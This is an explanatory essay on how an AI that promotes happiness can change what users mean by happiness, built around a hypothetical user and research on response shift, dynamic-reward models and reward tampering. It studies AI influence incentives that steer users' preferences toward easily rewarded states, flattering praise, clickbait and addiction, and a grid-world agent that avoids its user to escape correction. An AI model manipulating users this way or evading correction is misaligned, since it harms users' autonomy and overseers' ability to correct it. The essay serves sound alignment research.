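# When an AI that promotes happiness changes what people mean by happiness

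## What it means for an AI to change what people mean by happiness

An AI system that promotes happiness needs a working idea of what happiness is, which its developers generally take from people's ratings, words or choices. People's ideas of happiness change over a lifetime, and living with such a system may contribute to the change. The system can then end up promoting something its users no longer call happiness, or it can adopt their new idea, which they hold partly because of the system. This problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from older research on organisations, education and illness, where researchers have known since the 1970s that a training course or a treatment can change what participants mean by their answers to a questionnaire.

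Imagine a user, Mara, whose assistant was trained to make her happy, using ratings she gave at the end of each day. When she gave those ratings, being happy meant making progress on her own projects, which were translating a book and building a shed. On days when she made progress, she was usually also in a good mood by evening. The assistant can support her projects by tracking down an obscure idiom or asking how chapter four is going. It can also soothe her by telling her the chapter can wait, putting on some music, or handling an awkward email for her. Suppose that, for whatever reason, it often soothes her. After a year, Mara still wants to be happy and reports that she is, but she now uses the word to mean the absence of strain. She would once have called a hard day with ten pages done a good day, but now she considers it a bad one.

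Mara's *conception* of happiness is what she counts as being happy and how much each part of it matters to her. The assistant's *target* is the quantity that its developers trained it to increase, and its *learned concept* is the stand-in for happiness that it built from her old ratings. Her conception has changed, but the learned concept stays the same unless someone retrains the assistant. Whether the assistant has made her happier depends on whether one judges by her earlier conception, her later one or some other. The conception that one judges by is the *anchor*, and most of the disagreement is about which anchor to choose.

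In the story, the assistant need not have lied to Mara, and the change was not necessarily bad for her. Perhaps she was driving herself too hard, and a sensible friend would have said the same things about chapter four.

### Feeling happy, being satisfied and doing well

Part of the difficulty is that "happiness" has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes a state of mind from a life that goes well for the person leading it, which philosophers now mostly call well-being. Saying that someone has well-being is a value judgment, whereas saying that they are in a happy state of mind is a psychological description. That state of mind may be a feeling, roughly a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, or it may be satisfaction, a favourable judgment of one's life as a whole. The OECD's guidelines for national surveys (2025) also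 have separate questions for feelings, evaluations of life and the sense that what one does is worthwhile. They treat all of these together as only one component of well-being, alongside income, health, safety and many others.

These can differ within a single person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cancer patient may be more satisfied with his life than before the diagnosis, because he now looks at it with gratitude, and may still think he is worse off. Mara's case is similar. She used to use "happy" to mean something close to satisfaction, measured by her projects, and now she uses it to mean a feeling. Both are ordinary uses of the English word, so nobody can settle the matter by telling her she is using it wrongly.

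### What can lie behind a changed rating

Suppose Mara's evening ratings went up over the year. The simplest explanation is that her state improved and she reported it by the same standard as before. Maybe the assistant got her to see a doctor about her back, and now she sleeps better. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied planned change in organisations, called this "alpha change" in 1976. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) explains that we can call a change alpha only after ruling out a shift in the respondent's scale or in her understanding of the question.

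In *recalibration*, which Golembiewski called "beta change", a person's scale shifts, so they give the same state a different number. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of a man who rates his chronic back pain at five out of ten, where ten is the worst pain he can imagine. Then he has renal colic, which hurts more than he had imagined pain could. Afterwards he rates the same back pain at three.

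Howard and his colleagues encountered recalibration in 1979 while evaluating a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the programme was beneficial. Howard's group proposed that participants had changed their internal standard for dogmatism, and coined the term "response shift" for this change. Howard (1980) concluded in *Response-Shift Bias* that even a true experiment can give an invalid result if the intervention changes the standard by which people rate themselves. A company that ran a randomised trial of Mara's assistant would face this problem, because the users who got the assistant might have changed their standard while the control group kept theirs.

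*Reprioritization* is a change in how much each part of a good life counts. In another of Vanier and colleagues' examples, a car crash leaves someone with permanent motor deficits, and friendships may come to matter more for her quality of life than physical functioning does. Her use of the scale and her list of what makes up a good life may both stay the same.

In *reconceptualization*, the list itself changes. Someone who has been through a depressive disorder may come to count exhaustion as part of mental health, after previously counting it as part of physical health. Golembiewski called this "gamma change", and Bedeian and colleagues illustrate it with workers whose understanding of "peer leadership" changes between two surveys. They add that comparing the two sets of answers is then virtually meaningless, unless the intervention was meant to change that understanding. Teachers and therapists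 sometimes intend this kind of change, and we don't usually blame them for it.

Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, combined these ideas and added reprioritization. They wanted to explain how people accommodate to serious illness. Research on this had produced many odd findings, such as patients with life-threatening disease who report stable or even improving quality of life. They defined a response shift as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation that results from recalibration, reprioritization or reconceptualization.

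*Toward a theoretical model of quality-of-life appraisal* (Rapkin and Schwartz, 2004) breaks the act of answering into steps. To answer, Mara has to decide what the question covers, recall some experiences, compare them with a standard and combine the results. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, a paper from a working group on response shift, matches these steps to the three forms. A new standard of comparison is recalibration, a new way of sampling or combining experiences is reprioritization, and a new view of what the question covers is reconceptualization. An assistant that talks to Mara every evening could affect any of these steps. If it regularly brings up the pleasant parts of her day, she will have those parts in mind when the rating screen appears.

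Mara's story ends in reconceptualization. Ease used to accompany happiness often, and now it is what happiness means to her. She probably got there through reprioritization, as the pages counted for a little less each month. The two kinds of change are not sharply distinct. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical approach in which reconceptualization is the case where some part of the concept has zero weight at one of the measurements. Patients' own accounts are consistent with this. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies, found that the two commonly occur together.

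Specialists still disagree about the definition. Vanier and colleagues prefer a narrower one, in which a response shift occurs when people's scores change beyond what change in the thing measured can explain. Recalibration and the rest are then ways the discrepancy can arise. This definition works better for a hospital questionnaire, whose designers decided in advance what "quality of life" would cover, than for Mara, because no designer's definition of her happiness obviously outranks her own. The 1999 definition, which refers only to a change in meaning, fits her case better.

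The three forms also cause different problems for an AI system. If Mara has only recalibrated, what she counts as happiness hasn't changed, and a developer who knew how her new numbers map onto her old ones could convert them without changing the system's target. If the weights or the contents have changed, no such conversion exists, and someone has to choose which conception to use.

### Happiness as a bundle of features

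Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before moving to the company Aligned AI, argues that learned concepts are fragile in this way because most descriptive words label a collection of correlated features rather than anything more fundamental. For happiness, these features include a good feeling, smiling, a readiness to say "I'm happy" and certain chemicals in the brain. They also include a living subject with some continuity of memory, which is so obvious that nobody mentions it. In ordinary life, these features occur together often enough that any of several could serve as the definition.

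*Model splintering* happens when circumstances change and features that used to go together no longer do, so that a concept defined by them no longer clearly applies. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, use the example of death. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and came with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. If an AI system's reward depends on a concept that has splintered, the result is *reward splintering*, in which several versions of the reward fit the training data equally well but would lead to different actions in the world. Franklin and colleagues propose *concept extrapolation*, which means extending the old concept to the new circumstances while preserving as much of its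 meaning as possible.

Extrapolating a concept can give more than one result. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong points out that the old notion of temperature has at least two later versions, a quantity in physics and the way heat feels to us. Mara's old notion of a good day also has two, one built on progress and one built on ease. Progress and an easy evening mostly came together in her training data, so a learned concept built on ease would have fitted her ratings nearly as well as one built on progress.

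In Mara's case, the assistant itself separated ease from progress. Its policy, or way of choosing what to do, produced ease without progress, evening after evening. In the case of death, medicine broke the correlation and the AI merely failed to keep up. Armstrong describes a toy version of Mara's case in the same interview. An AI learns from pictures in which smiling people carry the written label "happy" and unsmiling people the label "sad". It then gains the ability to alter the writing, and before long some unsmiling faces carry the label "happy".

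That example is close to Mara's. The most awkward difference is that anyone can look at the doctored picture and see that the face isn't smiling, whereas Mara supplies her label herself, and the way she does so has changed. When the concept of death split, doctors and lawmakers could work out a replacement, and no police AI had been shaping their views. Mara is the natural person to ask which descendant of "a good day" is the right one, but her year with the assistant may have shaped her answer.

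### New situations and new labels

A standard distinction in machine learning helps locate the difficulty. Let X be Mara's situation and Y the label she gives it, "good day" or "bad day". If she changes jobs, the assistant will meet situations that were rare in its training data, but she may label any given situation just as she did before. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), following definitions by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, calls this covariate shift, in which P(X), the distribution of situations, changes while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the situation, stays the same. In *concept shift*, the relation between situations and labels changes. In the purest case, which *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) calls real concept drift, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not, so Mara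 gives a different label to a day with the same ten pages and the same headache.

The two kinds of change need different fixes. If Mara changes jobs, her old ratings are still correct for the days they cover, and the assistant needs examples from the new office. After a concept shift, the old ratings don't match how she would label the same days now, so collecting more of them from the archive would only reinforce the error. Mara has undergone both kinds of change at once, because the soothing changed both her evenings and what she thinks of them.

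The usual fix for concept shift is to retrain the system on fresh labels. Franklin and colleagues call such continual learning essential for concept extrapolation. Retraining is plainly right in many applications. For example, if customers' tastes change with the fashion, a shop wants to know the new tastes. But retraining treats the fresh labels as the truth the system should match, which is harder to justify when the system helped produce them.

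### The frozen target and the updated target

The developers can keep the original target or update it, and neither option is safe. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines both. In its example against freezing the target, a therapy chatbot learns what its user, Charlie, approves of at the outset and then works to satisfy those standards. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot is likely to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. The danger is *lock-in*, in which one set of evaluations becomes entrenched and later changes of mind are prevented or ignored. With a frozen target, Mara's assistant would keep pushing her toward chapter four, even though she may have lost interest in translation for good reasons of her own.

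Updating can also harm people. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily, but its training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She ends up with a bad diet, feeling no guilt and truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request. Mara's assistant, if retrained on her latest ratings, would likewise get full marks for an outcome it had helped make her approve of. Retraining it once a year instead of every night would mostly just delay this.

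Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of specifying what the AI should aim for when people's evaluations change. Each either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the only acceptable action was to do nothing. They also observe that changing the story around an example, while keeping its mathematics fixed, can make an objectionable influence look welcome. Mara's year could be described as a decline or as a recovery from overwork with the same ratings.

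There are five main proposals for choosing the anchor. One is to hold the assistant to what Mara meant before it began to influence her, because it did not shape that conception. Another is to follow what she means now, because she is the one living the life and her former self has no right to run it. A third is to use what she would have come to mean without the assistant, which allows for ordinary growth but excludes the assistant's influence. A fourth is to construct a conception from those she has held at different times, either by combining them or by working out what she would settle on after informed reflection. The fifth is to judge the change by how it came about, asking whether Mara understood how the assistant was changing her idea of a good day and could have stopped it.

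## How pursuing a learned target changes the people it was learned from

Mara's assistant learned from her ratings and acted on what it had learned. Over the year, its actions changed what she did with her evenings and, gradually, what she thought of them, so she began rating by somewhat different standards. If the developers retrain the assistant on her newer ratings, it will learn from those changed standards and the cycle will start again.

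Most methods for training AI systems on human feedback treat the person as a fixed source of information about what she wants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant targets the user's currently inferred preferences and makes no allowance for her changing. It also describes how a system's recommendations contaminate its later training data, so that users become more alike and the system serves them less well.

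*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, distinguishes two loops that could look the same in a company's pooled ratings. In an individual feedback loop, the system's decisions change a person who keeps using it, as happens with Mara, and her changed characteristics go into the next round of training. In a sampling feedback loop, the decisions change who is there to be sampled. If users who care about finishing things cancel their subscriptions because they are fed up with being told to relax, the average rating of a soothing evening will rise even though nobody has changed their mind. The developers would have to follow the same people over time to tell the two loops apart.

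### Habits, expectations and self-description

Help most ordinarily changes Mara through habit. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in which acting on a preference changes it. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the one they chose more and the one they turned down less, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Mara's commitment to the book is firm in general but probably shaky at nine in the evening after a bad day. If she takes the music instead of the chapter often enough, she may come to like such evenings for more than the relief they first brought. Tools have a similar effect because they make some actions easy and others awkward, and people tend to come to want what they can easily do.

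The rating screen can also contribute to this change. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. An assistant that asks Mara every evening how relaxed she feels is repeatedly suggesting that evenings are for relaxing. But the experiments on choice and framing mostly concern single decisions, and a change in which of two options someone prefers is much smaller than a change in their idea of a good life.

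Help can also change what Mara expects. In *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill*, Daniel Kahneman (2008) recalls that his wife, Anne Treisman, was convinced that people in California were happier than people elsewhere, although surveys found them no more satisfied with their lives. She argued that Californians get more pleasure, come to expect more, and so judge their lives by a higher standard. On an *aspiration treadmill*, people's feelings improve while their satisfaction stays the same. If Mara were on one, the assistant's ratings would drift back down as she got used to good evenings, and it would have to make her evenings better still to keep the same score. A system that learns from ratings could also get high ones by keeping her expectations low, which may be easier than improving her evenings.

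Kahneman tested his own idea and gave it up. His team asked large samples of women to reconstruct a day episode by episode and report how they had felt. Income, marriage and education mattered less for these feelings than for satisfaction with life, the opposite of what the team expected. Teachers in good and bad schools also differed more in their satisfaction with work than in their feelings at work, again contrary to the prediction. The team was so confident that it first misread this result as a success. These studies compared people in different circumstances, so they don't rule out that one person's standards rise when her evenings improve. Still, Kahneman's decision to drop the idea is a reason for caution about basing a theory of AI influence on rising expectations.

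The assistant may also change how Mara describes herself. The philosopher Ian Hacking (2006), in *Kinds of People*, uses the term *looping effect* for cases in which classifying people changes them, so that they no longer quite fit the classification. His easiest example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared, and some psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis. Unhappy people started to show the expected symptoms and then more bizarre ones. At first a patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, which became part of the standard picture, and therapists tried to draw out more. Hacking wrote in 1986 that there could never be bars for people with multiple personalities, as there were for gay people, but he went to such a bar in 1991.

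Hacking stresses that a name can't do this by itself. It also took people in distress, institutions such as clinics and talk shows, a body of supposed knowledge about causes, and experts to vouch for that knowledge. An assistant can fill several of these roles at once. If it tells Mara every Sunday that she is someone who does best when she slows down, it supplies the classification and the evidence (from her own ratings), and it acts as the expert on her. Its internal scores are unlikely to have this effect unless they reach her as words or as treatment. Hacking also warns against expecting any two cases to follow the same course, so his history offers a mechanism for Mara's change but no estimate of how likely it is.

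### A model in which evaluations can change

To work out when a system benefits from such changes, Carroll and colleagues extended the standard model of sequential decisions, the *Markov decision process*. This model consists of the world's possible states, the system's available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy with the highest expected total reward. A single reward function can't represent Mara's scores, because she scores the same evening differently in January and in December.

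Their *dynamic-reward model*, or DR-MDP, replaces the single reward function with a family of functions. Each function R_θ gives the evaluations of a person in cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her evaluations. The system's actions can change θ along with the rest of the world. One can then score any step using the evaluations from any cognitive state, so Mara's December evenings can be scored by her January evaluations, and vice versa.

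Carroll and colleagues take R_θ to be whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person in that state. Such methods can't cleanly separate a change in what she wants from a change in her mood or beliefs, and presumably can't separate it from a change in how she uses the scale either. With θ defined this broadly, the model would then count Mara as having new evaluations if she recalibrated, even if she still meant the same thing by happiness.

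A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by all the evaluations that the person could come to have. In the paper's main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Before exposure, Bob wants the AI never to do this, even if he were to become a believer. Once he is a believer, he wants it always to do this, so no policy is best by both evaluations. Writing a single reward function that takes Bob's outlook into account doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide whether to score the exposure by his objection beforehand or his approval afterwards.

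In this model, *influence* is defined relative to inaction, since Mara's evaluations might have changed over the year anyway as she got older or bored with the shed. Carroll and colleagues define the natural evolution of her evaluations as the courses they might have taken, with the probability of each, if the system had done nothing. A policy influences her if it changes those probabilities. An *influence incentive* exists when every policy that is best for the chosen objective influences her. These definitions require someone to specify what doing nothing would be, which is not obvious for a news feed that has to show something. Carroll and colleagues had to pick a default for their own news feed example, and they admit that the choice was somewhat arbitrary.

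### Ten sessions with Mara

Recommender systems that learn by trial and error usually count each click as it comes in and try to maximise the total. In a DR-MDP this is the *real-time objective*, which scores each step by the person's evaluations at that step and adds up the scores. It sounds reasonable, since it amounts to making people happy at each moment by their standards at that moment.

Suppose Mara can have two conceptions of happiness and the assistant can offer two kinds of session, supporting and soothing. Under her first conception, a supporting session is worth 5 and a soothing one is worth −4, because she loses an evening's work. Under her second, a supporting session is worth 2 and a soothing one is worth 9. She starts with the first conception and would keep it if the assistant did nothing. A single soothing session permanently moves her to the second. A real person would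 change more slowly, but this assumption keeps the arithmetic short.

If the assistant supports her for ten sessions, her scores total 10 × 5 = 50. If it soothes her for ten sessions, she scores the first at −4, by the standards she still has, and the other nine at 9 each, for a total of −4 + 81 = 77. Every best policy soothes her from the start, so the assistant has an influence incentive, even though nobody gave it the goal of changing her.

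| Conception that does the scoring | Ten supporting sessions | Ten soothing sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The one she has at each session | 50 | 77 |
| Her first throughout | 50 | −40 |
| Her second throughout | 20 | 90 |

The case is normatively ambiguous, because supporting is best by her first conception of happiness and soothing is best by her second. In the real-time row, the assistant's own choice of policy determines which conception is used to score most of the sessions, so the row is a less fair compromise than it might look. If the assistant soothes her, nine of the ten sessions are scored by the conception that the soothing produced.

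Soothing gets the assistant 9 points less than supporting in the first session (−4 instead of 5) and 4 points more in every later one (9 instead of 5). After three sessions supporting is still ahead, 15 to 14, but from the fourth session on soothing has the higher total. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 1. It covers cases with finitely many states in which the person has two possible sets of evaluations, each action's result is certain, and a change from the first set to the second is permanent. In these cases, if the system can get a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than without it, the real-time objective creates an influence incentive whenever the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward, is long enough. Mara's case meets this condition, since the averages are 9 after the change and 5 without it.

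Lowering that session's score under Mara's first conception from −4 to −50, in case she would hate what the assistant was doing to her, only moves the threshold from four sessions to fifteen. An assistant that sees her every evening gets through fifteen in about two weeks. The penalty under her first conception could instead grow with the length of the plan, so that it always outweighs the later gains. Carroll and colleagues reply to a similar proposal about Bob that his later self could raise its scores in the same way, so the two selves could keep outscoring each other indefinitely.

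The real-time total also counts a point by the first conception as equal to a point by the second, and it is disputed whether such comparisons between earlier and later selves make sense. They are especially doubtful if Mara's use of the scale has shifted too. If she now gives a 9 to a state she would once have given a 6, the assistant's whole lead of 27 points comes from that shift.

### Planning further ahead, or less far

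An obvious remedy is to shorten the assistant's planning horizon. An assistant that considers one session at a time will support Mara as long as she has her first conception, because 5 is higher than −4. Some kinds of influence are impossible for such an assistant because they take more steps than it plans for. Others, like soothing Mara, are possible, but the gains would come only in later sessions, which it doesn't consider.

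But influence can also do harm that only a system with a long horizon takes into account. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a better immediate reaction than ordinary news but leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations from then on. A system that plans one step ahead will choose the clickbait, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. Mara's assistant could do something similar by praising a weak chapter. She would be delighted that evening but would trust its praise less once an editor had read the chapter. An assistant with a horizon of one session has no incentive to withhold the praise. Even with a long horizon, a recommender that adds up reward over a fixed period will still serve clickbait at the end, when the lost trust no longer affects the total.

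Lengthening the horizon may in turn allow influence that takes longer to establish. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that can't discover how to make its users addicted while its horizon is short, but finds that this is the best policy once its developers lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait. There also needn't be a single threshold that separates safe horizons from unsafe ones. In one of their constructed cases, influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and 1 point less in each step after that, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence is best only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. So no horizon is safe in general, and developers would have to know which kinds of influence are possible in their own setting before they could choose one.

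A system's horizon is also easy to misjudge. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between an incentive that is present, because some behaviour would improve performance, and one that is revealed to the learner, because its training lets it learn that behaviour. Training on one step at a time can keep an incentive hidden. In toy tests, they added an outer process that ran several learners in parallel and periodically replaced the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. Learners meant to be short-sighted could then start giving up present reward for more later.

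The company behind Mara's assistant could do the same by accident if its engineers trained only on single sessions but released whichever version had the best monthly ratings. A version that happens to soothe her would be rated lower than the others for three sessions and higher for the rest of the month.

### Change that the system gains nothing from

Suppose now that the assistant has nothing to gain from changing Mara. It only supports her, and it finds idioms so quickly that she translates three pages in the time one used to take. She used to think a day was good if she had worked out a difficult sentence for herself. After some months, she thinks a day is good if she has translated many pages. Her idea of a good day changes even though this doesn't raise the assistant's score, since she gives a supporting session 5 both before and after the change.

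Krueger and colleagues point out that a behaviour can still occur incidentally after the incentive for it is removed. They think removing the incentive is often better than giving the system an incentive to preserve people's preferences, since people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

Whether the idiom-finder has an influence incentive depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues' definition includes side effects, so the idiom-finder has an incentive if every policy that helps Mara as well as it does also changes her. Under a narrower definition from earlier work, it has one only if control over her evaluations would itself affect the score. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broad definition because they doubt that accidental influence is reliably less harmful than influence that raises a system's score. Mara's case somewhat supports that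 doubt. If an assistant with a horizon of one session soothed her once by mistake, she would have her second conception, and soothing would then be the best policy at every horizon.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analysed a feedback loop between a generative model and its users' preferences. In each round, the model produces several items and a user picks one, with items that fit her current preferences more likely to be picked. The developers retrain the model on the picks. Her preferences then move part of the way toward the average of what the retrained model produces. The loop involves no planning, because each retraining only fits the model to the latest data.

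If the picks are the only data, small advantages compound from round to round. The process can end with the model producing a single item and the user's preferences settled on it. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". Any item can win, depending on where the process starts. They prove convergence only for starting points at which one item already makes up most of the output and the user's preferences are already close to it. They also assume that preferences move toward the output, so the proof shows where the loop leads if people's tastes follow what they see, but not whether they do.

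If the developers mix a large enough share of data from a fixed source into every round, the model and the user instead settle at a point that doesn't depend on where they began. For Mara, the fixed source might be a record of how she spent her evenings before she had the assistant, or of how people without one spend theirs. Whoever picks the source helps decide what she will end up wanting, and Wei and colleagues offer a method for choosing it to steer the result. In their equations, the user's preferences match the average of what the model gives her wherever the process settles, with or without fixed data. Mara would therefore tend to report being well served in a satisfaction survey at any of these points.

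Retraining can be falsely reassuring in the same way in Mara's case, because it can remove the errors that reveal a change in her conception. If the learned concept stays fixed, the change shows up as a prediction error, such as when the assistant predicts a 5 for a supporting evening and she gives it a 2. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looked for such errors in models that had learned participants' moral preferences from their earlier answers. In three of the four settings examined, the personal models got worse over time for some participants.

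When the developers retrain Mara's assistant, the error disappears. The assistant now correctly predicts that she will give a 2 for supporting and a 9 for soothing, so it soothes her. The company's dashboard shows accurate predictions and high ratings, as it would if the assistant had only learned her preferences more accurately. To tell these two cases apart, someone would need to have kept her old ratings and would have to ask her to score the same evenings again. A lower score for an old day with ten pages done would show a change, though recalibration alone could explain it.

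## The case for holding to what people meant before

The main argument for judging Mara's year with the assistant by her earlier conception of happiness is that the assistant had no part in forming it. If she judges by her present standards, she is like an examiner whom one of the candidates has coached for a year, even if the coaching was well meant. Her parents, a dull first job and the translators she admired presumably shaped her earlier conception, so it isn't purely her own, and it may not be wise. But the argument only requires it to be independent of the assistant.

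The earlier conception is also the one the user asked the AI to promote. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of Alice who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. She gave the first instruction to guard against such requests, so an assistant that simply obeys the later one defeats its purpose. In Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young Russian who will inherit large estates plans to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. When he does ask, in middle age, she may reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it.

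Mara asked for help being happy but didn't say what should happen if she changed her mind, so the argument from consent is weaker for her than for Alice.

Another argument is that the assistant gains nothing directly by changing Mara's evaluations if later changes can't affect its score. Carroll and colleagues call this the *initial-reward objective*. It adds up R_θ₀ over all steps, where θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start, so it scores an evening in June by her January standards. In Mara's case it has the intended effect, because by her first conception ten supporting sessions score 50 and ten soothing ones score −40. Developers may already be using something close to this objective without having chosen it, because a common method is to learn a model of people's evaluations and then train the system against that fixed model.

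### An agent that plans by its current standard

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) examine a related proposal in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. It addresses the worry that an agent trained to maximise a reward might interfere with whatever computes the reward, or with the feedback that updates it. An ordinary agent scores each future moment by the reward function it will have at that moment, so it can gain by acquiring a function that gives higher rewards. Under the proposal, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent scores every future it imagines by the reward function it has now, so acquiring such a function later adds nothing to the score.

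A robot in a small grid illustrates this. Its user wants it to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the robot passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The robot can also step on tiles that change what rocks and diamonds are worth. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both valuable and collects everything.

The current-function agent's behavior depends on whether it takes future corrections into account. If it foresees that a corrected version of itself would pursue diamonds, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though it will always keep its present function, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between these designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. For Mara,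 the design that ignores future corrections looks clearly better, since the other would give her assistant a reason to stop her from telling it that she has changed her mind.

Everitt and colleagues show that this better-behaved agent has no instrumental goal of influencing its reward function, meaning that doing so would not help it get more reward. They assume that the reward depends only on the state of the world and that the reward function does not itself affect that state.

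The second assumption is reasonable for a file on the company's server, but it fails for Mara's own idea of a good day, which helps determine whether she opens chapter four. An assistant that scores evenings by pages has no reason to tamper with its learned concept, but it may still have a reason to change hers, since what she wants affects how many pages she translates. The proposal therefore removes the direct reward for changing her evaluations, but other reasons can remain. Everitt and colleagues also leave side effects for later work.

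### Contentment produced by adjustment

Philosophers have long distrusted the kind of satisfaction Mara later feels. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A person forms an *adaptive preference* in this way, by adjusting their wants to what is available. In Elster's account, the adjustment happens without the person noticing and relieves the strain of wanting what they can't have. He used the idea against the form of utilitarianism that judges arrangements by the welfare they produce and measures welfare by satisfied wants. If a society's restrictions have shaped people's wants, the satisfaction of those wants is poor evidence that the restrictions are acceptable. Likewise, if Mara stopped caring about pages because her evenings kept going another way, her satisfaction with those evenings does little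 to justify them.

Elster contrasts this with *character planning*, in which a person deliberately sets out to change their own desires, as a Stoic might train himself to want less. The Stoic and the fox may end up equally content, but the Stoic chose the change. Elster adds that sour grapes usually involves thinking less of what one can't have, while character planning tends to involve thinking more of what one can. Mara's case doesn't fit neatly under either, because her scores went down for supporting sessions and up for soothing ones. It also differs from the fable because the fox couldn't reach the grapes, whereas the chapter was in the drawer the whole time and the assistant only made it easier to leave it there.

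Some adjustment is also sensible. In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences*, Donald Bruckner (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and he uses the person's own appraisal of a preference to tell which ones are. This test works well for someone who has come to terms with a bad knee, but it is less useful for Mara because the assistant may have changed her appraisal too.

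The most troubling cases involve deprivation. Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) discusses a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers reported being ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although there was little reason to think the women were healthier. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and expressed no anger about it. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they began to demand better.

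These cases are good evidence that people can be satisfied while seriously deprived. They are much weaker evidence for holding to what people meant before, because in Nussbaum's example the earlier conception is the one that had adapted to deprivation. An assistant that had learned what those women wanted before the programme, and had held to it, would have kept treating their lack of clean water as acceptable. Holding to an earlier meaning excludes adjustments to the assistant but keeps every adjustment people made before it arrived. Sen and Nussbaum ask what people are actually able to do and be, instead of appealing to an earlier self, and Nussbaum lists capabilities that everyone should have.

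### Keeping people as they were

Holding to the starting conception is a problem when that conception is bad. Suppose an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, and he already believes them when the developers learn his evaluations. The best policy under the initial-reward objective is to keep exposing him. If he later happens to lose his beliefs and wants the exposure to stop, his new evaluations don't count, so the AI actively causes lock-in by exposing him again until he believes.

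This problem can also arise when there is nothing wrong with the person's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who likes delivering finished dishes and doesn't care for handling onions. Each time he does a task, he comes to like it more. One day he is on the far side of the kitchen and about to carry an onion back, which would take almost no effort and improve the team's score. A robot that serves his initial preferences would block his way, because he might come to like handling onions and deliver fewer dishes later. Mara's assistant could have the same reason not to tell her that the local choir is looking for altos. She might enjoy singing and translate less, since choir practice is on Thursdays, when she usually translates.

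### Parfit's poet

Carroll and colleagues show that the initial-reward objective can push people away from the conception it serves. They adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is living as a poet, he will hate it. By his initial evaluations, the best policy is to get him writing and keep him at it indefinitely, even though he would then rate every step −10. In general, there is no limit to how badly people can come to rate their lives under a policy that is optimal by their initial evaluations.

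A second example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is less plausible, shows the mechanism more clearly. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can get him to drink two only by getting him to aim for three, so it makes him anxious about dehydration. He now drinks two, which fully satisfies his original standard, but he rates the result at −5 because he is worried and falls short of his new standard.

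Derek's defenders could reply that he accepted the unhappiness in advance. His ambition was never about happiness, so his case doesn't directly show that an assistant aimed at happiness would have the same result. But holding someone to an earlier conception of happiness can also leave them unhappy. Suppose Mara's assistant keeps her translating every night until she dreads it. Each of these evenings still counts as good by her January conception, because she got the pages done.

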